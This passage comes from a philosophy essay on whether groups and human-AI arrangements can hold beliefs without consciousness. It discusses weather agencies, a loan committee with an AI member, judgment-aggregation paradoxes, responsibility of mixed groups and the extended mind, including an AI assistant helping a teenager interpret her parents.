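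Overgaard and Salice have a reply, because they see no reason in principle why unconscious information could not be much better connected. A speaker might use her information about a grammatical rule to answer questions and correct textbooks, and revise it when she meets a counterexample, although the rule never seems true to her. Our intuitions are not much help in deciding whether she believes it. The people we know who rely on a claim this widely also find it true on reflection, so we can't tell from ordinary cases which of the two makes the state a belief. The woman who considers a question and draws a blank is strange partly because other things do seem true to her. A weather agency that has no experience at all isn't drawing a blank in that sense. The example of the commander therefore shows that belief takes more than acting on a claim for one purpose, but it doesn't show that belief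 also requires consciousness.

How does the forecasting system do on this test? It revises its picture of the atmosphere all the time, since each analysis corrects a short-range forecast in the light of new observations. AIFS does not do this by itself. Each of its runs starts from the physics-based analysis, and not from what AIFS predicted last time. If anything here holds a view and revises it, it is the whole arrangement of models, data and staff. (ECMWF is also testing a version of AIFS that works directly from observations. It goes through the latest 30 hours of them before it makes a forecast, so in future one model might do more of the revising.)

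Reliance is harder to establish. Ana's agency may use the forecast in its bulletins, its flood warnings and its advice to airports. But suppose its maintenance office has booked roofers for Thursday afternoon and nobody there has looked at the forecast. If the manager cancels them as soon as someone mentions the rain, this is a lapse like Ana's when she leaves her umbrella at home. If each department routinely plans around whatever forecast suits it, the agency publishes a claim about Thursday that it doesn't take to be true. There is no sharp line between these cases because reliance is a matter of degree, and the functionalist will have to accept that belief is too.

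The football club may well do worse on the reliance test. Suppose the board announces that the team will win the league in order to cheer up supporters, but the finance department budgets for third place and the sponsorship team sells contracts on the same assumption. On this test, the agency might believe what it says while the club does not. The Argument from Endorsement, however, applies equally to both, since neither has experiences.

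### If groups do not believe, what do they have?

Anyone persuaded by Overgaard and Salice still has to explain what happens when an agency forecasts rain or a club predicts a title. One suggestion is that groups *accept* claims. For the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and to accept it is to have a policy of treating it as true. During a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. K. Brad Wray applies this distinction to groups, as Szanto reports in *How to Share a Mind* (2014). He argues that people can't change their beliefs at will, but a group can adopt a view because it serves the group's goals, even against the evidence. Wray concludes that what we call group beliefs are acceptances.

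Gilbert responds to objections of this type that if group beliefs lack a feature critics call essential to belief, perhaps the feature isn't essential. This can't settle the matter alone, because one could defend almost any ascription of belief in the same way. Szanto replies more specifically that a group with a coherent outlook can't simply pick its views, because each has to fit the others and the evidence for the outlook to stay coherent.

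The two examples differ here as well. FC Barcelona's board can decide on Monday to express confidence and on Tuesday to stop, which looks like acceptance, whereas the weather agency can't decide that Thursday will be wet. A director who ordered a sunny forecast for a national holiday would be overriding the agency's method of finding out what the weather will be. Acceptance is still an attitude towards a proposition, and a board adopts it at a particular time. So even if Wray is right that groups have no beliefs, they could have attitudes that are active at a given moment.

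Overgaard and Salice mention a more modest fallback: groups have states like a speaker's grammatical information, which guide behaviour and carry content that nobody takes to be true. Such states may be all a social scientist needs to predict what a group will do. Overgaard and Salice also note that their argument doesn't directly apply to group desires or intentions. But it is awkward to keep those while giving up group beliefs. A person who wants a beer but has no idea where to find one won't do anything in particular about it, and a club that wants to win the title likewise has to act on some picture of which players would help.

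Szanto is more ambitious and thinks that groups can have minds. He calls them zombie minds, after the philosophers' term for a being that functions like a person but feels nothing. A group has such a mind if it meets three conditions:

- It has beliefs, goals and intentions that help to explain what it does.
- It keeps these reasonably consistent, responds to evidence and acts on them.
- It brings them together into a single point of view, from which it can assess what it ought to believe and do, and change its mind.

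Two people who share an intention to garden tomorrow don't yet meet these conditions. They begin to when they also have a view about what to do if it rains, because the intention and the view then bear on each other. Szanto accepts that such a mind, unlike a person's, has no experience and no immediate knowledge of its own states. Ana usually knows what she thinks without checking, but a group has to find out from votes, discussions or internal reviews, and can be wrong about what it thinks.

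Szanto argues that "mental" and "conscious" don't mean the same thing, and that we count reasoning and sensitivity to norms as mental whether or not they involve consciousness. That is a fair point about the words, but Overgaard and Salice can grant it and still deny that the group *believes* anything. Szanto's third condition requires the group to endorse its conclusions, which Overgaard and Salice say an unconscious group can't do. He needs something like the reliance account to explain how it could. He also holds that a group mind has no bearer, individual or collective, which makes it difficult to say who is taking the claim to be true.

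A weather agency doesn't fit all of Szanto's description of groups. He says that groups can draw conclusions from observations only through discussion and deliberation. Forecasting models turn observations into forecasts without discussion, and physics-based models already did so when he was writing. Automation therefore gives the agency a capacity that Szanto thought groups lacked, but it doesn't give the agency conscious experience.

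Baysan agrees with Szanto that groups can have attitudes without experience, but he draws the opposite conclusion about minds. His argument has four premises:

1. Some groups have, or could have, propositional attitudes.
2. A property is mental only if nothing but a being with a mind can have it, just as only living things can have biological properties.
3. A being has a mind only if it is the kind of being that there is something it is like to be.
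4. There is nothing it is like to be a group, and there could not be.

It follows that beliefs and desires are not mental states, even in people. The agency's belief about the rain would be real, and of the same type as Ana's, but neither belief would be mental. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Overgaard and Salice would reject the claim that groups could have attitudes. Baysan assumes functionalism to support that claim, which gives them little reason to accept it. Someone else could reject his definition of a mind and say that attitudes and experiences are two kinds of mental state, and that groups can have only attitudes. Baysan admits that his disagreement with this person is almost verbal. His disagreement with Overgaard and Salice is substantive, because they deny that the agency has the belief at all.

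If beliefs aren't mental, Baysan needs to explain why it feels like something when Ana thinks that it is sunny. He answers that experiences typically accompany her belief when it is active. She sees blue sky, feels warmth on her skin and perhaps hears herself say "it's sunny". He suggests that these experiences together play the causal role of the belief, or in his terms *realise* it. In an agency, something other than experience would play that role. The belief is therefore never itself an experience, although in Ana's case experiences may play its role. This requires a version of functionalism on which having a belief means having *some* property that plays the role. If the belief were instead identical with whatever plays the role, Ana's active belief would be mental.

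This neatly explains how the same attitude could be active in both Ana and the agency, but the choice of experiences is doubtful. Seeing a blue sky normally causes the belief that it is sunny, so it is odd to say that the belief consists in seeing it. Ana can also think that it is sunny while sitting in a windowless office, where she sees no sky and feels no warmth. Baysan can say that another experience plays the role there, perhaps the sound of the words in her head. But then it seems to matter very little which experiences she has, and one may wonder whether the belief ever consisted in them.

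## A committee with an AI member

A forecaster who publishes a figure she doubts disagrees with her agency, but most of the model runs support the agency's view. A committee can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects.

### Three votes against, and the loan goes through

Suppose Ben, Carla and an AI agent decide on loans for a bank. All three read the same files, and each has one vote. A bakery wants to borrow £200,000 to open a second shop. Under the bank's rules, the committee should approve the loan if and only if three conditions hold: the bakery will make a profit of at least £40,000 next year, its building would sell for at least £200,000, and the new shop will attract at least 300 customers a day. The members estimate these figures separately.

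| | Profit of £40,000? | Building worth £200,000? | 300 customers a day? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | No (£36,000) | Yes (£220,000) | Yes (350) | No |
| Carla | Yes (£45,000) | No (£180,000) | Yes (320) | No |
| AI agent | Yes (£44,000) | Yes (£210,000) | No (260) | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the members vote on the loan itself, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on each condition and approve the loan when all three pass, each condition passes by two votes to one and the bakery gets the loan. The committee then holds that the bakery meets all three conditions, although no member thinks so.

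The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. The mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed something similar in 1837, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to groups of any kind (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) gives an example with the same pattern as the loan. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the guard would work, and a majority thinks they can bear the loss of pay, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

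The loan also passes if the committee averages its members' estimates instead of taking yes-or-no votes. The averages are a profit of about £41,700, a building worth about £203,300 and 310 customers a day.

The approval may even be reasonable. Suppose that each member is right about any one condition 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that each condition was as likely as not to hold before anyone looked at the file. Going by his own judgement alone, Ben should put the chance that all three conditions hold at about 13% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who knows all nine votes should put the chance for each condition at 80%, because one yes and one no cancel out and leave a single yes. The chance that all three hold is then about 51%. A bank would want better odds, but the committee has evidence that no member has alone. Members who trust one another's judgement this much should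 each move towards approval once they know the votes. How much the committee's view differs from its members' views therefore depends partly on how willing they are to learn from each other.

### Why counting votes differently doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They ask for a procedure that takes the members' judgements and produces a set of judgements for the group. It has to meet three conditions:

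- **Universal domain.** The procedure works whatever the members think, so long as each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** Nobody's votes have extra weight. If Ben and the AI agent swapped all their votes, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The procedure treats all claims alike. Whether the group accepts a claim depends only on which members accept it, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.

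The group's own judgements must also be rational. They must be complete (the group accepts either a claim or its negation whenever the question comes up), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee all this if a group of two or more has to judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

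A smaller loan shows why. A florist asks for an overdraft, which depends only on whether her profit is high enough and her building is valuable enough. Ben accepts that she meets both conditions, Carla accepts only the one about profit, and the AI agent accepts only the one about the building. Three claims therefore have two supporters each: that the profit is high enough, that the building is valuable enough, and that the two conditions don't both hold. Given anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the committee has to accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that both conditions hold, and therefore that the profit is high enough, which it has rejected.

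Raising the number of votes required doesn't help, because the group would still accept all three claims or reject all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later, stronger theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that doesn't assume anonymity. Suppose the group's view on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and the group accepts whatever its members unanimously accept. For a set of questions like the florist's, the only procedure that always gives rational results is then a dictatorship, in which one member's judgements become the group's.

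A real committee therefore has to give something up. If it votes on the conditions and derives the verdict, it gives up systematicity, because it decides some claims by voting and another by logic. List and Pettit point out that the members also have to agree on which claims come first, and that people often disagree. The committee could instead require more than a bare majority. With four claims to decide (the three conditions and the loan), a threshold above three quarters guarantees consistency, which in a committee of three means unanimity. The committee would then turn the bakery down without a view on any of the conditions, so it couldn't explain what was wrong with the application.

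Another way to avoid inconsistency is to give one member the final say. List and Pettit have company directors in mind, but Ben and Carla might give the AI agent this role by habitually voting with it because it is usually right. The committee's judgements would then be consistent, since they would all be the AI agent's.

### An opinion of the committee's own

List and Pettit conclude that a group can ensure that its judgements are rational only by being less responsive to its members on some questions. This matters most for groups that last. They imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless the party goes back on one of its promises, they limit what it can decide, whatever most members think about the cuts.

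Their later book *Group Agency* (2011) makes this central to its account of group agents. A group agent has procedures that keep its beliefs and aims reasonably coherent and lead it to act on them. Because the procedures have to protect coherence, the group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. This independence is only partial, since anyone who knew the procedure and all nine votes on the bakery could work out that the committee would approve the loan. But nobody could work it out from the members' opinions of the loan alone, which are all against it.

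The loan committee is closer than the ship to the kind of case Rupert's opponent needs. On the ship, the navigator believed whatever the team supposedly believed, so his belief could explain the turn. No member of the committee believes the bakery qualifies. Rupert can reply that the clerk paid out the money because she believed the committee had approved the loan, and that the committee approved it because of nine votes and a rule.

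That seems to explain the payment. The committee's later behaviour is harder to explain without mentioning its view. Suppose the bakery returns in the spring for another loan secured on the same building. A committee that keeps to its earlier judgements will treat the building as worth at least £200,000, even though Carla still disagrees and a newcomer with no opinion may have taken Ben's seat. Rupert could explain this by the minutes and the members' willingness to follow them, but a functionalist will say that this only describes how the committee has the view. If the committee instead values the building at whatever figure suits the business of the day, it fails the reliance test from the weather agency, and the approval was just a vote.

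So far it hasn't mattered whether the AI agent believes anything. List and Pettit's proof requires only that each member supplies a rational set of yeses and noes. But suppose that the AI agent has no attitudes and only produces words. Ben and Carla disagree about both the profit and the building, so the committee's views on both would depend on a vote that expresses no belief. The committee's yes can still be about the building, because the people who set up the agent and read its output understand it that way. A moderate phenomenal intentionality theorist could accept that. But it would be hard to describe the committee's view as a combination of its members' views, since one of the three would have none.

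### Did the committee judge anything?

Suppose the committee meets at ten, and by half past the members have voted on all three conditions. A spreadsheet adds up the votes and displays "approve" because each condition has passed. A clerk copies this into the minutes. When, if ever, did the committee judge that the bakery qualifies?

The minutes are only a record, and List and Pettit's own description separates a judgement from its record. They model judgements on acts of assent and dissent, and describe judgements that a group endorsed earlier as "now a matter of record". Ben and Carla made conscious judgements before the votes, but none of them was a judgement that the bakery qualifies. The only remaining candidate for that judgement is the step in which the spreadsheet combines the results. This step has the form of an inference from three premises to a conclusion, but a lamp that lights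 only when three switches are all closed works the same way, and it doesn't judge anything.

A different meeting makes a better case. Carla reads out the result, and Ben objects that nobody in the room wants to lend the money. The committee can stand by its approval or reconsider one of the conditions, since a group can reject an unwelcome conclusion and stay consistent by giving up a premise. The members discuss the building's value for ten minutes. The AI agent finds that a similar building nearby sold for less, lowers its estimate to £190,000 and changes its vote. The condition about the building now fails two votes to one, and the committee withdraws its approval.

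During those ten minutes, the committee's judgement that the building is worth £200,000 is active in Bartlett's sense, because it affects what the members say and what the committee does next. One might object that the members do all the reconsidering, but Carla has thought all along that the building is worth only £180,000, so she is helping to decide what the committee should hold, not reconsidering her own opinion. Her thoughts about the committee's judgement are hers, and thinking about a judgement is different from making it. But the whole exchange takes a claim that the committee relies on, tests it against new evidence and replaces it, which is what a functionalist would expect an episode of judging to do.

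The bare tally is a much weaker candidate for a committee judgment. If nothing could have led the committee to question the result and nobody uses it afterwards, the procedure has produced little more than a record. Overgaard and Salice would say that the committee judged nothing at either meeting, because it has no conscious thoughts apart from its members'.

### Three copies of one model

In another version of the committee, two more copies of the AI agent replace Ben and Carla. All three copies have the same training, receive the same file and instructions, and run without random variation. Each estimates a profit of £44,000, a building worth £210,000 and 260 customers a day. The conditions about profit and the building pass by three votes to none, while the condition about customers and the loan itself both fail by three votes to none. Voting on the conditions and voting on the loan give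 the same result, which one copy would have reached alone. Three identical copies count as one judge for this purpose, and Mongin remarks that the two methods coincide when there is only one judge.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns procedures that must work for any combination of rational opinions. Groups avoid the problem if their members' opinions are similar enough, even if not identical. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that opinions are similar enough if the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then yields the judgements of the member in the middle. The original committee can't line up like this, because each member is alone in rejecting a different condition and so would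 have to stand at an end of the line, but there are only two ends.

Identical copies therefore remove the best evidence that the committee has a view of its own, which is a difference between its conclusion and its members' views. This doesn't prove that it has none, because there is also no difference when three people happen to agree about everything. But those people could have read the file differently, and their procedure might then have led the committee to a conclusion that none of them accepted. That can't happen with identical copies that have identical information, so it seems more accurate to say that the bank has consulted one adviser three times.

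Language models often choose their words partly at random, so copies can give different answers to the same question. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of accepting each of the three conditions, with each judgment independent of the others. If the copies vote on the conditions, the committee approves about 72% of applications. If they vote directly on the loan, it approves about 52%. So the two methods give different results for about one application in five, even though every vote comes from the same model.

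Unlike Ben and Carla, these copies disagree by chance. A copy that answers no has departed from the model's usual answer, and the majority vote tends to restore that answer. The committee can overrule all three copies and still match the model's usual answer on each condition. If anything here has a stable view, it is probably the model.

Giving the copies different information changes this. If one reads the bakery's accounts, another inspects photographs of the building and the third studies the street, they may disagree for reasons, much as people with different experience do. The committee can then draw a conclusion from evidence that no copy has seen in full. (Whether copies of a model could share an intention is another matter, since people who intend something together do more than agree.)

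### When the committee does wrong

Replacing people with AI agents might barely change a committee's judgements but still affect whether anyone can blame the committee for them. Storrs-Fox discusses this in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. He expects companies like Boeing to employ AI agents as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, which would make these companies mixed groups. When such a company does something terrible, each person's share of the blame may be small. He compares this to the infected blood scandal in Britain, in which many people's decisions led the National Health Service to give contaminated blood products to thousands of patients.

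Storrs-Fox argues that we can't always blame the company's human members as a group agent, because in many mixed groups the humans wouldn't form one. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form a group agent, because they have no shared goals or actions apart from the company's. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, it is hard to see how that would turn the left-handed ones into an agent. Ben and Carla are in a similar position. Without the AI agent, they are tied on two of the three conditions and have no rule for breaking a tie.

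The comparison with left-handed employees is weaker where the people in a mixed group have an organisation of their own. Left-handed employees rarely meet as a group, but a bank's board might consist entirely of people while AI agents do the work below it. The board could then be a human group agent inside the mixed one. Storrs-Fox can accept this because his claim is about many possible mixed groups, not all of them.

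Storrs-Fox thinks that a mixed group, like any agent, can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties a carpet is annoying but not culpable, and he notes that many authors take the same view of AI systems, at least for now. A company made up of people can grasp moral matters through them, and if AI agents join it, the remaining people can still provide that grasp. But Storrs-Fox adds that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it was able to apply its moral grasp to that act. For a mixed group, this means that people must have played an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

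Suppose the bank lets a set of AI agents approve small loans overnight, and its staff see only the monthly totals. One night the agents lend a landlord the money he needs to evict forty families. The staff would have seen at once what was wrong with this loan, but they had no opportunity to review it. By Storrs-Fox's standard, the bank may well not be culpable for the loan. It could still be culpable for letting loans go out unread, because people made that decision and could have foreseen the danger. Requiring a person to approve every loan wouldn't help much if she had to approve four hundred an hour, because she could hardly apply her moral grasp to any of them. Storrs-Fox doesn't specify in this article which roles people have to fill. At the Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, held in Oxford in July 2025, he spoke about whether mixed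 groups can be blameworthy. His website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

None of this counts against the bank's having beliefs and intentions. A dog can want to go outside without being to blame for anything, and in the same way the overnight agents could give the bank an intention to lend for which it isn't culpable. (Whether a court would hold the bank liable is a separate question again.)

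People have a larger role in another argument, on which blame requires something like sentience. Some machines can already weigh evidence, judge what ought to be done and control what they do, yet most of us don't resent them. They seem to lack any capacity to feel that they have done wrong. A bank on its own would lack this capacity too, but it could acquire it from its members. Suppose that Carla, in her work for the bank and because of her role there, takes up the bank's point of view and feels ashamed of what it did to the forty families. On this argument, the shame belongs to the bank, although Carla feels it.

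If that is right, a bank isn't entirely without experience, and an AI agent that feels nothing can't take Carla's place. The argument holds that the bank's shame combines a feeling that occurs in Carla with judgements and concerns that come from the bank, and that the combination belongs to the bank. But it doesn't introduce a second subject of experience, and it isn't clear why the combination should belong to the bank. A barrister may feel indignant on her client's behalf, in her role and from his point of view, but nobody would say that this makes him feel indignant. A defender can answer that Carla is part of the bank, whereas the barrister isn't part of her client. Overgaard and Salice's example of small conscious beings inside Jack suggests that being part of something isn't enough, because the beings' judgements would be theirs and not Jack's. Storrs-Fox's view doesn't depend on settling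 this. A dog presumably has feelings but doesn't understand right and wrong.

Could an AI agent ever provide that understanding? In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible under certain conditions. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots could not be responsible, even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, on which an agent's autonomy depends on its history as well as its present abilities. Someone whose values come from brainwashing may reason as well as anyone else, but she lacks the autonomy that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's engineers deprive it of autonomy in a similar way. They add that if robots can't be moral agents,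 they can't share responsibility as members of a hybrid agent, a collective of humans and machines. They also argue that such a collective could not itself be morally responsible.

This argument may exclude too much, because people design organisations too. The bank's founders chose its aims and wrote its rules before it made any loans. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe four cases of morally responsible groups that pose problems for existing accounts of how an agent's history affects its responsibility. One possible answer is that a bank's members can rewrite the rules its founders gave it, while an AI agent normally has no say in its own training. That answer would not apply to a bank that left the rewriting of its rules to AI agents.

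## A person who thinks by writing with an AI assistant

Unlike the loan committee, a person who works out what she thinks by writing to an AI assistant has no rules for combining opinions, and it is often hard to tell her contribution from the assistant's. Some philosophers would call this a single mind that extends beyond her body, rather than a group of two. They first argued for this view with the example of a notebook. If part of her thinking happens on a page or a screen, where nothing is felt, there might be an unfelt attitude without a group.

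### Otto's notebook and Eve's diary

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

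Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. One could say instead that Otto only believed that the address was in his notebook. But he uses the notebook for almost everything, so every explanation of his behaviour would then need an extra belief about it. They think this is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. (A footnote says that the two authors' names appear in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.)

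Clark and Chalmers count only some written records as beliefs. Otto's notebook entries qualify because he rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant, can easily find things in it, and automatically endorses what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure this is necessary.

Otto's belief is a standing one. Turner (2021) points out in *The extended mind argument against phenomenal intentionality* that when Otto reads the entry and thinks "53rd Street", that active thought presumably takes place in his head. Turner needs a case in which the active thought also extends beyond the head, and takes one from Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts. They imagine Eve, a teenager who is upset with her parents and writes in her diary that they don't listen to her or appreciate her. Writing helps her work out what she thinks of them, rather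 than just recording a judgement she has already made, and the words on the page influence what she thinks next.

### Output that becomes input

Clark later described this kind of process as a self-stimulating loop. He compared it to a turbo-driven engine, which uses its own exhaust to boost its power. In the same way, a thinker produces something and then takes it in again, which helps drive the same thought forward. If Ana multiplies 47 by 36 on paper, she writes 282 (six times 47), then 1,410 (thirty times 47), and then reads both numbers to add them. She needn't remember the first number while she works out the second.

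Experiments provide some evidence that people use their surroundings like this. In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers report that turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, whereas choosing the button and turning the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players press the button both to find out whether a shape will fit and to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking. Their principle is that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in her head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

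Turner builds the following argument on these loops:

1. When someone thinks in a self-stimulating loop, her active mental state extends into the environment.
2. Some of these states are propositional attitudes, such as Eve's judgement that her parents don't listen to her.
3. All active propositional attitudes have source intentionality.
4. So some states with source intentionality extend into the environment.
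5. No conscious propositional attitude extends into the environment.
6. So some states with source intentionality are not conscious.

If this is right, phenomenal intentionality theory is false, because it holds that source intentionality comes only from conscious experience.

Step 5 draws on Chalmers, who doesn't think consciousness extends as belief does. He argues that a state is conscious only if its information is *directly* available for controlling what the person says and does, and that a state is extended only if the person interacts with something outside her through perception and action. The information in Eve's diary has to travel from the page to her eyes and then to her visual cortex before it reaches whatever controls her behaviour. That route is indirect, so the part of her thinking on the page can't be conscious.

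Chalmers added the requirement about perception and action because of cases like Diva. In Clark's example, she loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit linked to her brain restores it. Even the strongest critics of the extended mind agree that Diva's thinking could take place partly in the circuit, so a thesis that covered her would be too easy to accept. Excluding such cases leaves open whether consciousness could extend into a directly connected circuit. Turner replies that he needs only the claim that no conscious attitudes *actually* extend, and nobody yet does division with a circuit like Diva's.

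### Why aboutness might need consciousness

Phenomenal intentionality theorists have arguments that don't depend on how people use diaries. Searle starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane, for example, can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle argues that no fact about unconscious brain processes or behaviour settles which way she is thinking of him, and that only consciousness could. This is why he ties standing beliefs to conscious thoughts. A functionalist can answer that the two thoughts have different effects. Lois may ask for help if she thinks Superman has come in, but she won't if she thinks it's Clark Kent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick makes a related objection, that Searle's notion of a "way of thinking" already has consciousness built into it.

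A second argument concerns how definite our thoughts are. A Martian who knew every physical fact about us might be unable to tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is one there is the other. Saul Kripke made a similar point about arithmetic. Suppose Ana has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything she has done fits the hypothesis that by "plus" she means addition, but it also fits the hypothesis that she means "quus", an operation that gives the same results when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Yet she surely means addition, and phenomenal intentionality theorists say this is because of what it is like for her to think the thought.

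This requires thoughts to have an experiential character of their own, beyond any words and images that go with them. Horgan and Tienson support this with sentences like "Visiting relatives can be boring". It can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and understanding it each way seems to feel different although the words are the same. Robert Wilson tested this on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, with sounds and pictures from television in his mind, and later had the same thought without them. If he is right, the feel of a thought can vary while its content stays the same. The argument also assumes that the physical facts don't fix what we think, which many philosophers will deny. Dennett would question whether our thoughts are as definite as they seem.

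Kriegel holds that an intentional state represents something *for* someone, and that only phenomenal intentionality theory can explain this. *The Role of Valence in Intentionality* (Anderson, 2017) describes an example from William Robinson, a functionalist about aboutness, who imagines sending a robot to collect a prescription. It finds a map, takes the right buses, pays and comes back. Robinson thinks that its word "pharmacy" really is about the pharmacy, but he admits that the robot's words ultimately have no point *for it*. Anderson takes this further and develops a version of phenomenal intentionality theory that centers on the capacity for good and bad feelings, such as satisfaction and frustration. On that view, a being could be conscious of what its thoughts were about and still lack beliefs if nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

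These arguments give a theorist some reason to keep the theory and reject a step in Turner's argument. The simplest option is to deny that the mind extends beyond the person, as Rupert has already argued.

### A tool for thinking or a part of it?

Rupert accepts that people rely on their surroundings far more than psychologists once assumed. But he thinks that Eve's diary *supports* thinking that she does in her head, so he rejects step 1. He gives several reasons:

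- Things outside the head work differently from things inside it. Old memories can get in the way of new ones, for instance, but an old entry in Otto's notebook doesn't make a new one harder to read.
- Eve's brain can think without the diary, whereas the diary contributes nothing without her brain.
- Psychologists study people who persist over time, and this would be harder if a mind grew whenever someone picked up a pen.

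Clark replies that he never required outside processes to match inside ones in detail. They may contribute something quite different, and excluding them for that would be prejudice. Some mechanisms inside the brain also depend one-way on others, and we still count them as cognitive. Psychologists can still study Eve, because her thinking remains centred on her body even if it isn't confined to it. He adds that Rupert seems to picture tools as supplying information to an inner overseer who does the real thinking, and that the brain has no such overseer.

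Clark's replies show that Rupert's reasons don't exclude the diary, but Clark also needs a reason to include it. Coffee helps Eve to think, and thinking late at night may lead her to make more coffee, yet the coffee isn't part of her judgement about her parents. The diary is different because its words mean something and affect her thought because of what they mean. But they mean something only because Eve and other people read English. If she writes "Visiting relatives can be boring", the ink is the same whether she means going to see relatives or having them come to see her. So the best reason to treat the diary as part of her thinking brings back the question of where its aboutness comes from, and the phenomenal intentionality theorist can answer that it comes from Eve.

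Turner could reply with his argument that things outside the head help determine the content of an attitude. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. On their view, he believes that the museum is on 51st Street, so changing the notebook is enough to change what he believes. That may be so, but changing a road sign also changes what it indicates, and the sign's intentionality is still derived.

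The theorist can also question step 3. Turner regards it as uncontroversial and finds it hard to see how an active thought could borrow its aboutness as a sign does, but some phenomenal intentionality theorists think it can. Brian Loar held that much of what we think gets its content from connections to other mental states, and ultimately from experience. On his view, Eve's thought that her parents don't appreciate her may be about them because it is linked to her seeing and hearing them. If so, the thought could be active and extended and still get its aboutness from her experience.

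### Is Eve's judgement unconscious?

Even if we accept that Eve's judgement extends onto the page, there is another problem: steps 4 and 5 then imply that the judgement isn't conscious. Turner accepts this consequence. But Eve's judgement is conscious if any judgement is, because she is upset, she is thinking hard about her parents, and it certainly seems true to her that they don't listen.

The natural view is that her judgement has a conscious part in her head and an unfelt part on the page. Chalmers's argument then shows that the conscious part doesn't extend beyond her head, but not that a judgement with an external part is unconscious as a whole. Phenomenal intentionality theory can allow such a judgement, because the conscious part can be what makes the whole about something. Turner would have to show that the unfelt part has source intentionality by itself, which is implausible for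 a few lines of ink.

Even if he could, the unfelt state would belong to Eve, who is conscious, as Carruthers's unconscious decisions belong to a conscious person. So it would not be an attitude without a conscious subject in either sense. The whole system also includes Eve, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto *himself* is best seen as an organism together with his notebook, so on their view extending the mind makes the subject larger.

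Turner suggests another argument that would avoid this. A group of scientists may come to understand something over several years that none of them understands alone. This understanding seems active because it unfolds through their experiments, and there may be no conscious group that has it. If so, and if all active attitudes have source intentionality, then some source intentionality is again unconscious. Turner offers this only as an illustration and says it would need a detailed study of group agency. The example comes closer to a state without a conscious subject, but it makes step 3 much less secure. Step 3 was plausible for Eve because a person's thoughts are our standard examples of source intentionality, whereas the group's understanding could easily get its intentionality from the scientists.

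### The diary answers back

An AI assistant can offer Eve reasons she hasn't thought of, whereas her diary contains only what she puts in it. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person, such as a partner, secretary or collaborator, could play the notebook's role. They thought what mattered was a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. They doubted that the internet would qualify unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but such people are no longer very unusual.

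Suppose that Eve writes to an AI assistant instead of in her diary. Her parents have refused to let her go on a £600 school trip, and she writes that they don't trust her. The assistant reminds her that she mentioned last week that her father's hours at work had been cut, and suggests that her parents might not be able to afford the trip and would rather not say so. Eve remembers that her mother cancelled the family holiday. She writes that the refusal isn't about her, and that her parents are ashamed about money. The assistant replies that "ashamed" may be too strong, since they may just not want her to worry. Eve keeps the word because she remembers how her father looked at dinner.

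Eve concludes that her parents refused because they can't afford the trip and are ashamed to tell her. The assistant contributed the idea about money, while Eve contributed the holiday, the shame and the look on her father's face. Neither would have reached this conclusion alone that evening. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) calls such processes "midtended" because they lie between creation that a person steers from within and thinking that extends into things outside her body.

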